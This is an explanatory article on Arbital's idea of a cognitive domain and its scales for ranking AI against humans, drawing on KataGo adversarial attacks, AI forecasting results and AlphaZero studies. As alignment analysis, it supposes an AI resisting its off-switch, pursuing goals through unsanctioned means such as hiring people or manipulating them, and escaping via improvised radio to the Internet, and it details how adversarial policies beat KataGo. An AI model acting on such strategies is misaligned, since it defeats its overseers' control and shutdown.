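# "Cognitive domain" in Arbital's scheme for measuring AI ability relative to humans

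## What Arbital means by a domain

On Arbital, a cognitive domain is a subject matter or class of problems that an algorithm or agent reasons about. Arbital is an explanatory website with a large body of writing on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that people can safely run. Its writers often compare AI systems with humans, and these comparisons usually hold for one kind of problem at a time, because a program may outperform every human at one task and be useless at another.

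Arbital set out to be a successor to Wikipedia. Its team tried hosting intuitive explanations of mathematics and then online debates, but neither worked, according to *What's up with Arbital?*, a 2017 status report. Too few people would spend the time to write good explanations, and the team disagreed about how to approach debates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who had the idea for the site, kept writing about alignment there. The project ended in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement by the team that runs the forum LessWrong, puts Yudkowsky's contribution at about 250,000 words. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, also alignment researchers, wrote for the site too, according to the same team's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), which dates the writing to about 2015 to 2017.

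By the end, the original site loaded slowly and users could not log in. The LessWrong team therefore copied its public pages to LessWrong, with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. The entry on cognitive domains is now on LessWrong and, with the same text, on the AI Alignment Forum, a related site. An older mirror of Arbital is still on GreaterWrong.

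Much of Arbital's use of the idea of a domain is in its account of "advanced agent properties", the abilities that make an AI powerful enough for alignment problems to arise. *Advanced agent properties* describes sufficiently advanced AIs as those that make special safety methods relevant and can be decisive in large-scale events. Its examples include an AI that learns domains nobody built into it, one that understands people well enough to manipulate them, and one that devises strategies its makers did not foresee. Yudkowsky, whom Arbital's index of editors credits with the page, keeps the term informal on purpose. The aim is to predict which problems each ability brings.

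His worked example is the off-switch. An AI might resist being switched off if it knew that it was a computer, that it had an off-switch, and that its goals would be less likely to be achieved once it was off. It would also need to reason backwards from goals to actions across many domains, which Arbital calls cross-domain consequentialism. Engineers who want an AI to accept shutdown therefore need to watch for both this self-knowledge and cross-domain consequentialism, and they may need a solution before an AI first acquires them.

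### Three sentences and two examples

Arbital's three-sentence entry *Cognitive domain* takes the word from cognitive science and defines a domain as "a subject matter, or class of problems" that some algorithm or agent is reasoning about. A robotic car operates in the domain of "legally and safely driving in a city". The part of the car that plots a route might have a different domain, such as finding low-cost paths between two nodes in a graph whose edges have costs. The entry doesn't discuss measuring ability, but other Arbital pages use domains for this when they call an AI superhuman, efficient or uncontainable within a domain.

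A graph here is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). For a route planner, the nodes are junctions and the edges are stretches of road, each of which might be labeled with the number of minutes it takes to drive. Suppose the car is at junction A and has to reach D. The two stretches through B take 4 and 3 minutes, and the two through C take 2 and 6. The planner returns the route through B because it takes 7 minutes in total rather than 8. The calculation does not include cyclists, red lights or rain. The planner avoids a street that is legally closed to cars only because somebody left that street out of the graph.

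Domains nest only in the sense that one component is built into another, and a component's domain can be quite unlike that of the whole machine. The planner is part of the car, but its problems are not a subset of the car's problems, since the same routine could route parcels between depots or data between computers without any change to its code. The definition needs the words "algorithm or agent" because a path-finding routine has a domain even though it has no goals and does not physically act on the street.

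In Arbital's wording, the car "is operating" in its domain, while the planner only "might be operating" in the one about graphs. The caution is reasonable, because an engineer could just as well describe the planner's domain as getting passengers across town quickly. A planner with flawless arithmetic and a map five years out of date does very well if its domain is graphs and badly if it is transport. Any claim about how good a system is "in its domain" therefore depends on how the domain is described.

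Arbital files the entry in a glossary because readers could confuse "domain" with its other meanings. Under the rule in Arbital's *Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)*, a word that readers could mistake for ordinary English, such as "value", needs its own short page for quick reference. Mathematicians use "domain" for the set of inputs to a function, web addresses have domains, and Arbital itself used the word for the sections of the site to which authors submitted their pages.

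### A class of problems or a unit of knowledge

The glossary entry also has a one-line summary, which defines a domain slightly differently, as "an allegedly compact unit of knowledge" whose ideas "interact mainly with each other and less with ideas in other domains". Arbital displays this summary beside links to the entry, and it also appears at the foot of Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains*.

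City driving is a single domain if a domain is a class of problems, since the car must reach its destination through traffic without breaking the law or hitting anyone. But the knowledge it requires comes from several fields. How a tyre grips a wet road is part of mechanics, and the rules on right of way are part of traffic law. A good guess about whether a man on the kerb is about to step out draws on what the system has learned about people in general. Much of this knowledge is more closely related to ideas outside driving than to the other things a driver has to know, so someone who defines domains by units of knowledge might reasonably deny that city driving is one.

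The two accounts also differ when separate classes of problems draw on the same knowledge. Driving in Paris and driving in Milan could be listed as two classes, but a system that can do one has nearly all the knowledge it needs for the other. Route planning counts as a domain on both accounts, because finding short paths through a graph is a clearly defined class of problems, and the ideas that solve it are closely related and have almost nothing to do with cars.

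The word "allegedly" in the summary matters because calling something a compact unit of knowledge is a claim about how ideas depend on each other, and that claim can be wrong. Anyone can define a class of problems, such as "questions that reach the help desk on a Tuesday", without making a claim that could be false. On its page about distances, Arbital calls the question of which domains "can be compactly separated out" "a theory-laden assertion" in the harder cases, so people with different theories of how minds work will draw the borders in different places.

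Which account of a domain a writer needs depends on the claim. To report that a program outplays every human at some game, a writer only has to specify the game. Predicting that an AI trained to design cars will stay ignorant of human psychology requires much more, because it assumes that knowledge of car design really is separate from knowledge of psychology. The full definition covers both uses with the phrase "a subject matter, or class of problems", without distinguishing them. Reading "domain" as a class of problems is the safer default because it assumes less.

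### Which options count

Unlike both accounts, Arbital's *Real-world domain* covers what the reasoner can do about its problems. It defines a domain as a class of problems that someone can aim an AI program at, and each domain has characteristic options. For example, a program wins at Go by outputting good moves, and a car gets safely to its destination by turning, accelerating and braking.

The real-world domain contains all of reality, so any means of reaching a goal counts as an option. A chess player could try to win by making funny faces to distract the opponent. Someone solving a driving problem could earn a salary and pay for an Uber.

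Arbital distinguishes a domain as broad as reality from one that is merely realistic, again using driving as the example. A robotic car has to compute its answers in real time, in a world that moves continuously instead of in turns. Its sensors and knowledge are imperfect, a deer could wander across the road, and sometimes a tyre blows out. A standard robotic driver handles all of this with the steering and the accelerator. If the driver instead starts running a hedge fund and uses the money to hire a human to drive the car, the road is no messier, but the driver's options are now so broad that only the whole of reality contains them.

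How messy a problem is and how wide a range of options it allows therefore vary separately. The ordinary robotic car has few options, even though its problem is messy. The chess player who pulls faces has unlimited ways to win, although the game itself is tidy.

The hired chauffeur also drives legally and safely in a city, so the hedge-fund plan fits Arbital's description of the robotic car's domain. Defining a domain in the sense that matters here therefore requires specifying which means count, as well as describing the problem. The designers of an ordinary robotic car do this when they build software that searches only over steering angles and speeds.

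Whether a system acts in the real-world domain depends on its reasoning, not on where its effects land. The ordinary car pushes a tonne or two of metal through a real street and still does not act in that domain. "If you can reason like this", Arbital says, then you are acting in the real-world domain. This conflates the ability to consider such options with the act of taking one. The hedge-fund driver takes one, but a human chess player who could pull faces and simply plays good chess also passes the test, although every visible action is a chess move. Somebody who saw only the moves could not tell this player from a chess program, so good behaviour inside a narrow task is weak evidence that the system behind it has equally narrow options.

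Arbital counts acting in the real-world domain as an advanced agent property and expects it to follow from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn new domains as humans can. The argument is that a system that can learn about finance and hiring could use either one as a means to some other end. This is plausible, but generality may not be quite enough, because a system could know how hedge funds work without seeing a hedge fund as a way to get a car across town. *Advanced agent properties* treats the ability to see such uses separately, as cross-domain consequentialism, and says it probably requires generality.

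Games make the contrast between narrow and unlimited options easy to see, because their rules define every legal move. Arbital calls a game's bare mathematical structure a "logical game". As a logical game, tic-tac-toe is tiny. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and the players can fill the squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. A computer can check every line of play and confirm that neither side can force a win. After that, more intelligence cannot improve play.

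Arbital treats tic-tac-toe as fully explorable unless the real task is to beat a human player, whom an agent might bribe or distract. An AI cannot beat perfect play on the board, but it may well use such tactics to beat a person who knows the perfect strategy. Nobody can list everything that might work on a person, so Arbital classes human psychology as a rich domain, one whose strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search.

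## Ranking an AI against humans within one domain

Once a writer has fixed a domain and the options that count in it, they can compare an AI's performance there with people's. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* divides the possible results into eight levels. The levels are relative to humans because some dangers depend on the gap between an AI and the people who program or operate it.

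| Level | Meaning | Arbital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators or programmers cannot do | Computer chess in 1966, against a human master |
| Infrahuman | The AI is clearly weaker but makes some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | The AI wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
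| High-human | The AI matches exceptionally able people | Chess programs shortly before 1996 |
| Superhuman | The AI wins every time | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | The AI gains nothing more from human advice | Chess programs in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The AI is better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock experts | Computer arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
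| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Computer checkers in 2007 |

The human opponent changes from row to row, and a level means little unless the writer names the opponent. The programs of 1966 and 1986 face a master, but the home computer of 1991 faces a strong amateur and might still have been infrahuman against a master.

Some domains allow strongly superhuman performance because humans are far below the maximum possible. Arithmetic is easy, for example, but a computer can do it billions of times faster than a person. In other domains, the AI exploits regularities that humans have not understood. One such domain is Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Human masters had thought that a perfect player would be only one or two handicap stones better than they were. After playing the program AlphaGo, they raised their estimate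 to three or four.

### What each level means for safety

Arbital attaches a concern to almost every level. Operators of a strictly infrahuman AI do not expect any of its tactics to surprise them. An infrahuman AI might surprise them with a tactic, but not with its overall performance. At the par-human level, people start to lose to the AI, so no safeguard can depend on a human beating it or on a barrier that roughly human ability could get past. If safety depends on such a contest, the designers have probably already broken Arbital's "non-adversarial principle", the rule that they should not build an AI that works against them.

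A high-human AI will probably notice a strategy that a human would notice, but a par-human AI could well miss it. A superhuman AI may use strategies that its operators cannot foresee, and may do things that are possible in principle but too hard for people. An efficient AI notices every opportunity that a human notices, including "instrumentally convergent" strategies such as gathering resources, which help with almost any goal. If we can see that such a strategy would help an efficient AI, we should assume that the AI can see it too.

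A strongly superhuman AI may act faster than people can react, and it may win from a much worse starting position. Optimality adds no particular danger, but the concept is useful because only a known limit on performance can rule out strongly superhuman play, as it does in tic-tac-toe.

Tic-tac-toe also shows that an AI can reach one level without meeting the requirements of every level below it. People can learn to play perfectly with a little practice, so a program at the top level is no better than they are. In a rich domain, an AI can be strongly superhuman without being efficient, because it can still make moves that human masters can see are wrong.

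### Superintelligence as a claim about every domain

*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a shorter scale of five levels: subhuman (or infrahuman), par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. It compares the AI with humanity in general rather than with its operators, so a subhuman AI does worse than most people. It has no "efficient" level. A weakly superhuman AI always beats most people and usually beats the very best. A program that loses one game in twenty to the world champion would qualify, although it fails the longer scale's requirement that a superhuman AI always wins.

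On this page, a superintelligence is an AI that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition has to allow for optimal play because no AI can be strongly superhuman at games such as tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky traces the concept to I. J. Good, who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

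This is a very high bar, because an AI would fall short if it beat everyone by only a small margin at even one task where it still had room to improve. But the definition does not require unlimited ability. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to obey physical limits, and compares it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but will still burn through a flame-retardant suit.

### Efficiency and the policy test

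Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot tell in advance which way its estimates will be off. It is instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of within the same domain.

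An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but we should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led us to expect the error and correct for it. Arbital compares this to the share prices of large companies, which can be badly wrong even though nobody can reliably predict 10% changes a month ahead. Instrumental efficiency has no similar comparison, because a market price is not a choice between plans. Nobody knows how to put a hundred million dollars into a market and get back a nuclear plant design that no engineer could improve.

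Yudkowsky turns instrumental efficiency into a test of claims about what a superintelligence would do. Let U be the agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and E[U | π] is the utility that the agent can expect from following it. Suppose somebody says that the agent will follow π0, and a human can name another policy, π1, for which it appears that

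E[U | π0] < E[U | π1].

The claim about π0 is then refuted by default. Suppose someone predicts that a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can, would trade with humans because trade would bring it a million paperclips. If a listener can describe a way to get two million with the same resources, we should stop expecting the AI to trade. It may not use the listener's plan either, since it may have found a better one. If it does trade, either the listener's plan had a hidden flaw or trade was worth more than anyone realised.

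The test assumes efficiency, so it is a good reply only to somebody who already grants that an AI is extremely capable but predicts that it will overlook an obvious opportunity. It also requires us to know the agent's goals and to estimate both policies well enough to rank them.

In chess, the words "within the same domain" mean that the observer has to find a better legal move. Without this restriction, even a program that played perfect chess would fail to be efficient, because any human can see that distracting its opponent could get it a better result from a lost position. Since the policy test covers only chess moves here, passing it gives us no reason to expect a program to resist being switched off. For an agent that acts in the real-world domain, the restriction does not rule out any plans.

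### Whether chess programs are efficient

Arbital's pages are inconsistent about chess. The page with the eight levels puts computer chess "somewhere around" efficiency in 2016, but according to the page on efficiency, instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. The reason given is that when a strong chess program makes an odd move, we still seriously consider whether a human has found a better one.

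Part of the disagreement is about who the observer is. According to the efficiency page, a modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, but perhaps not relative to an international grandmaster with hours to think. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates this with two engines. Someone watching an engine from 1985 might notice that it moves its queen more often than winning requires. An ordinary player watching one from 2015 can find no such habit and can explain its moves only as probably leading to a win.

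The pages also measure different things. The evidence for 2016 comes from "advanced" or "centaur" chess, where a human and an engine play as a team. Arbital says these teams were starting to lose to engines playing alone, but it includes a request for a citation and offers as support only that a web search found little recent news of the format. Interest may have faded because the humans had become useless, or for an unrelated reason. Even well-documented losses would show only that human advice does not help on average. A grandmaster might still predict a rare kind of engine mistake that hardly ever decides a game.

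### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go provides much better evidence that a program can be superhuman without being efficient. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits". The team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

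The team trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. While choosing its moves, it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no direct access to the weights. It trained first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing whenever passing could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

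A second round of training produced a different attack. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

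The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific mistake, which people can exploit too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

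KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to a person who knows the trick, since that person can predict the error and set it up. Strictly speaking, it isn't superhuman by Arbital's definition either, because it does not always win. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A long record without visible mistakes is weak evidence of efficiency if nobody has searched hard for them.

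KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the existing adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against a defended version at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, in case the flaw came from the network design. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

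| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | Ring, from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
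| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. All the other attacks are variations on the ring, and humans can easily handle them. The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But even after training on many examples, KataGo had not learned the general idea of a vulnerable ring, which an amateur picks up quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces its own style of play may never explore such positions.

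### How much depends on efficiency

A commenter on Arbital's efficiency page objects that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency. The commenter takes the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way", but people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. The safety problem and an AI's economic value don't seem to change in kind when humans lose their last advantage. Efficiency is therefore enough to produce many interesting effects, though almost none of them require it.

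The objection responds to the page's claim that corporations are not superintelligences. The page argues that corporations make mistakes that outsiders can see for years, and that a company's share price often jumps when it finally fires its chief executive. The commenter accepts that corporations may not be superintelligent on this definition, but still thinks the comparison with AI is useful, because we can ask how to align an organisation with human values and some of the answers may carry over to AI.

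A commenter replying in the same thread argues that we should expect efficiency from enough cognitive power, and that markets and games offer familiar precedents. The commenter also uses the concept to briefly answer people who predict that a very capable AI will choose a plan that a human could improve on, and to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. The commenter concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. GreaterWrong's mirror of Arbital doesn't name the writer of either comment.

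The objection is right about where problems begin. Yudkowsky expects most alignment problems to appear before full superintelligence, and says that assuming superintelligence is usually sufficient but rarely necessary. KataGo also supports the objection, since it outplays every professional in normal games but lacks something that amateurs have. The reply goes too far in dismissing an AI that is not efficient in any domain as irrelevant on the grounds that it could not even play superhuman chess. KataGo shows that superhuman play does not require efficiency. The defence of efficiency as a check on predictions about extremely capable AI still holds, because the policy test was only meant for such agents.

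### Placing AI forecasters on the scale

Forecasting is a harder domain to grade than chess or Go because the best humans and the best AI systems are now close. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a tournament in early 2026 in which 173 AI bots estimated the chances of events in politics, business, science and other fields. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of ten leading bots. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −1.25 per question, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

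*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots reached −0.26 in the summer tournament, a difference from zero that was far from statistically significant. Compared with these professionals, the bot team is high-human on Arbital's scale. It is not superhuman, because it does not always win.

The grade changes if we look at single bots. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer, and nine had done so in the spring. The grade also depends on which bots make up the team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so "AI" as a whole did much worse than the best ten bots.

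The choice of humans can matter even more. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, reports that a bot using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among 1,130 humans, in the top 3%, in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. Among the 54 people who took part most, it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle. The same forecasts are high-human against the public and roughly par-human against committed forecasters. A few months later, an AI won the seasonal Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). One win doesn't show that an AI would always win, but it is hard to reconcile with any level below high-human.

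An AI's rank also depends on how the domain is defined. In the spring, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, and only nine of the questions were multiple-choice. If the pattern held up, an AI could be ahead in numerical forecasting and behind in multiple-choice forecasting, and its grade in "forecasting" would depend on the mix of questions.

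Other tests of standard questions agree with the team results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. The blogger Scott Alexander goes slightly further and says AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) he treats conditional questions as an open challenge. A traditional question might ask whether the Democrats will win the next election, and a conditional one how their victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. People who want advice on a decision often need answers to conditional questions, and they can't tell from parity on traditional questions how good the AI's answers will be.

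## When humans cannot foresee what an AI will do in a domain

A grade on Arbital's scale shows how well an AI performs, but people guarding against the AI also need to know what it might try. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable relative to us in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and so cannot sharply predict what it can and can't do.

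Uncontainability is relative to a particular observer and domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. The same novice easily contains it in the wider world, because they know it won't reach out and knock over the board. Yudkowsky considers uncontainability in the real world one of the most critical advanced agent properties.

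The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, but something can be unpredictable without being uncontainable. For example, nobody can predict what a program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random will print next, but we know it will be one of those two words. Containing an agent requires knowing its range of options, even if we cannot tell which one it will take.

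### Deep Blue and Vinge's Principle

Agents usually become uncontainable by being smarter than the people watching them. On Arbital, *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence.

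Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore cannot predict all its moves.

The argument works for chess because anyone who knows the right move can play it, whereas a spectator may know exactly where a sprinter will run without being able to keep up. The argument also does not show that a program with unpredictable moves has uncontainable strategies. A novice can list all 20 legal opening moves, and Deep Blue is certain to choose one of them. The program is uncontainable on the board because too many plans might follow for the novice to list.

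### The same probabilities, opposite results

Deep Blue's programmers could still predict that it would try to win. As we become more confident in a program's strength, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue.

Suppose a spectator gives a probability to every move that Deep Blue might make next. The spectator can be perfectly calibrated without any skill, by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities for Deep Blue. In any position, the spectator therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves. But the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to play badly.

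The difference builds up over many moves. Suppose the spectator always assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that are fatal blunders, without knowing which moves these are. RandomBlue then blunders on 5% of its turns, so its chance of playing 40 turns without a blunder is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Deep Blue calculates where the moves lead and may avoid every blunder. If the spectator knew Deep Blue's code and had unlimited computing power, they would assign 100% to Deep Blue's next move, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue.

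A surprising move also means opposite things. Let EU[y] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after a move y. Ignoring ties, Deep Blue plays z only if

EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y.

If Deep Blue plays a move z that the spectator thought unlikely, z probably has a strength the spectator missed, and Deep Blue's opponent is in more trouble than the spectator realised. If RandomBlue plays the same unlikely move, the randomly chosen move is probably bad, and RandomBlue's opponent should win sooner.

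This interpretation of a surprising move is only as reliable as the spectator's reasons for trusting the program. KataGo, for example, did make a mistake when it let the adversary capture its ring of stones.

Under Vinge's Principle, we can still know some things about agents smarter than ourselves. If we found a huge alien machine, we could recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. Anyone designing a successor more intelligent than themselves must rely on the same kind of abstract reasoning, because they have to approve the design before they can know the successor's exact actions.

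### Running Deep Blue by hand

A commenter on Arbital's page about the principle objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper. The commenter doubts that Deep Blue is more intelligent than a person who can carry out the same steps slowly. They argue that if it is more intelligent only because it is faster, the principle applies only when there is a time limit.

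Arbital partly answers this by saying that programmers lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". A person who executes the program line by line is using the program's method instead of their own understanding of chess. Working this way would also be far too slow. If a program examines a million positions per second and a person needs a minute for each, the person would need about two years to reproduce one second of the program's work.

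Even with unlimited time, the person would not be a counterexample, because they could use the same calculations to choose their own moves and would then play as well as Deep Blue, as the principle requires. The commenter is right that a claim about who is more intelligent should specify how much time and equipment each side has. But the calculation on paper gives only one move in one position, so the person would still not know what the program could do in positions they had not worked through.

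### Surprises from weaker systems

An AI can also be uncontainable without being smarter than its observers. Yudkowsky describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches a part of a rich domain that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

Arbital mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by making random changes and keeping the ones that score best. The algorithm had to produce a clock circuit and did so by arranging transistors into a radio. It had no knowledge of electronics, but it tried arrangements that an engineer would have had no reason to consider.

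Even amateurs can beat KataGo's adversary at Go, so it is another example. Checking that an AI is weaker than its operators therefore does not rule out unexpected strategies, although the operators have a better chance of dealing with them.

### What makes a domain rich

Arbital calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, when its strategies are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and its known rules do not let us easily show that some event or goal is out of reach. Arbital's notes give a spectrum of examples that runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the Internet to the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go because it has a human opponent.

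The Arbital entry *logical game* distinguishes real-world chess from logical chess, where the universe contains only the board and two players without bodies, and the rules of chess are unbreakable laws of physics. It classes only real-world chess as rich. Nobody can search all the strategies in logical chess either, but the rules allow some easy proofs about what cannot happen. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square will never reach a dark one. A strong program can still bewilder a novice on the board, so an agent can be uncontainable in a domain that is not rich.

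Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that real problems are rich, or could be for all we know, because most real things are connected to many others. Someone trying to win a real game of chess can play a move likely to fool this particular opponent. They can also annoy the opponent, offer them candy, drug them, shoot them, switch the pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. An AI might use badly designed circuits as a radio to reach a wireless network and build a smarter agent on the Internet.

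Entanglement alone does not prove that a domain is rich. A pebble thrown on Earth affects the Moon gravitationally, but according to Arbital's notes, this is useless to an AI because it could not isolate any effect that it controlled. The argument depends on interactions that an agent can use, and the hard part is knowing that we have found them all.

Because "almost all" is vague, Arbital also gives a numerical version: we should assign at least a 1/3 probability to any superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability Oracle". (GreaterWrong's copy is missing the fraction bar, so it reads "13".) This Oracle is an imaginary AI that can only output proofs, from the standard axioms of set theory, of theorems chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof, outputs a single 0 or 1, and is then destroyed.

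Arbital does not derive the 1/3, and the numerical version is about agents, so it does not measure what share of domains are rich. It works better as a rule for designers. Someone who thinks a particular AI is probably containable can accept that they have a 1/3 chance of being wrong, but they can't sensibly build the AI as if that chance were zero.

### Strategies we would not recognise

In the cases so far, we may fail to think of a strategy but understand it once we see it. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it can use facts we don't know to form strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. His example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring in cool water from a river, but if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work. They wouldn't know how pressure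 relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

A person from the 11th century could still understand an air conditioner if someone explained the physics, whereas a chimpanzee could not. Arbital leaves open whether a superintelligence would have strategies that we could never understand, even with an explanation.

One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is that we know little about some domains, such as human psychology, which is complicated and which people have often exploited in surprising ways. Another is that earlier generations were wrong about what was possible. People in the 10th century could not have recognised many of the 20th century's best solutions, although they had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th. We would be safe from similar surprises only if we were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

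We understand some other domains very well. Chemists know the rules of chemistry in detail and can trace them to the behaviour of molecules, so we can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations, is weaker evidence against faster-than-light travel to places nobody has visited before. If undiscovered physics allowed such travel, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived.

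The arguments against strong uncontainability are strongest when someone has specified the means as well as the goal. Chemistry rules out one way of making gold, but an agent that only needs some gold can buy it. The Fermi paradox provides little evidence about methods that would leave no trace visible across space, such as a new way to manipulate people. We can't use the historical argument to identify which of our beliefs will fail, but it suggests that relying on a general feeling that we have thought of everything is risky.

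No agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain. In logical tic-tac-toe, for example, we already know how to play perfectly, and no hidden fact could improve on that.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can recognise a superhuman program's strategies. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas inside the program that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles.

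AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a direction v in the space of these numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and found the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers in the preferred and the worse line. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present throughout the line that AlphaZero chose. They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid.

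The team kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they fit AlphaZero's games no better than they fit games between human grandmasters.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

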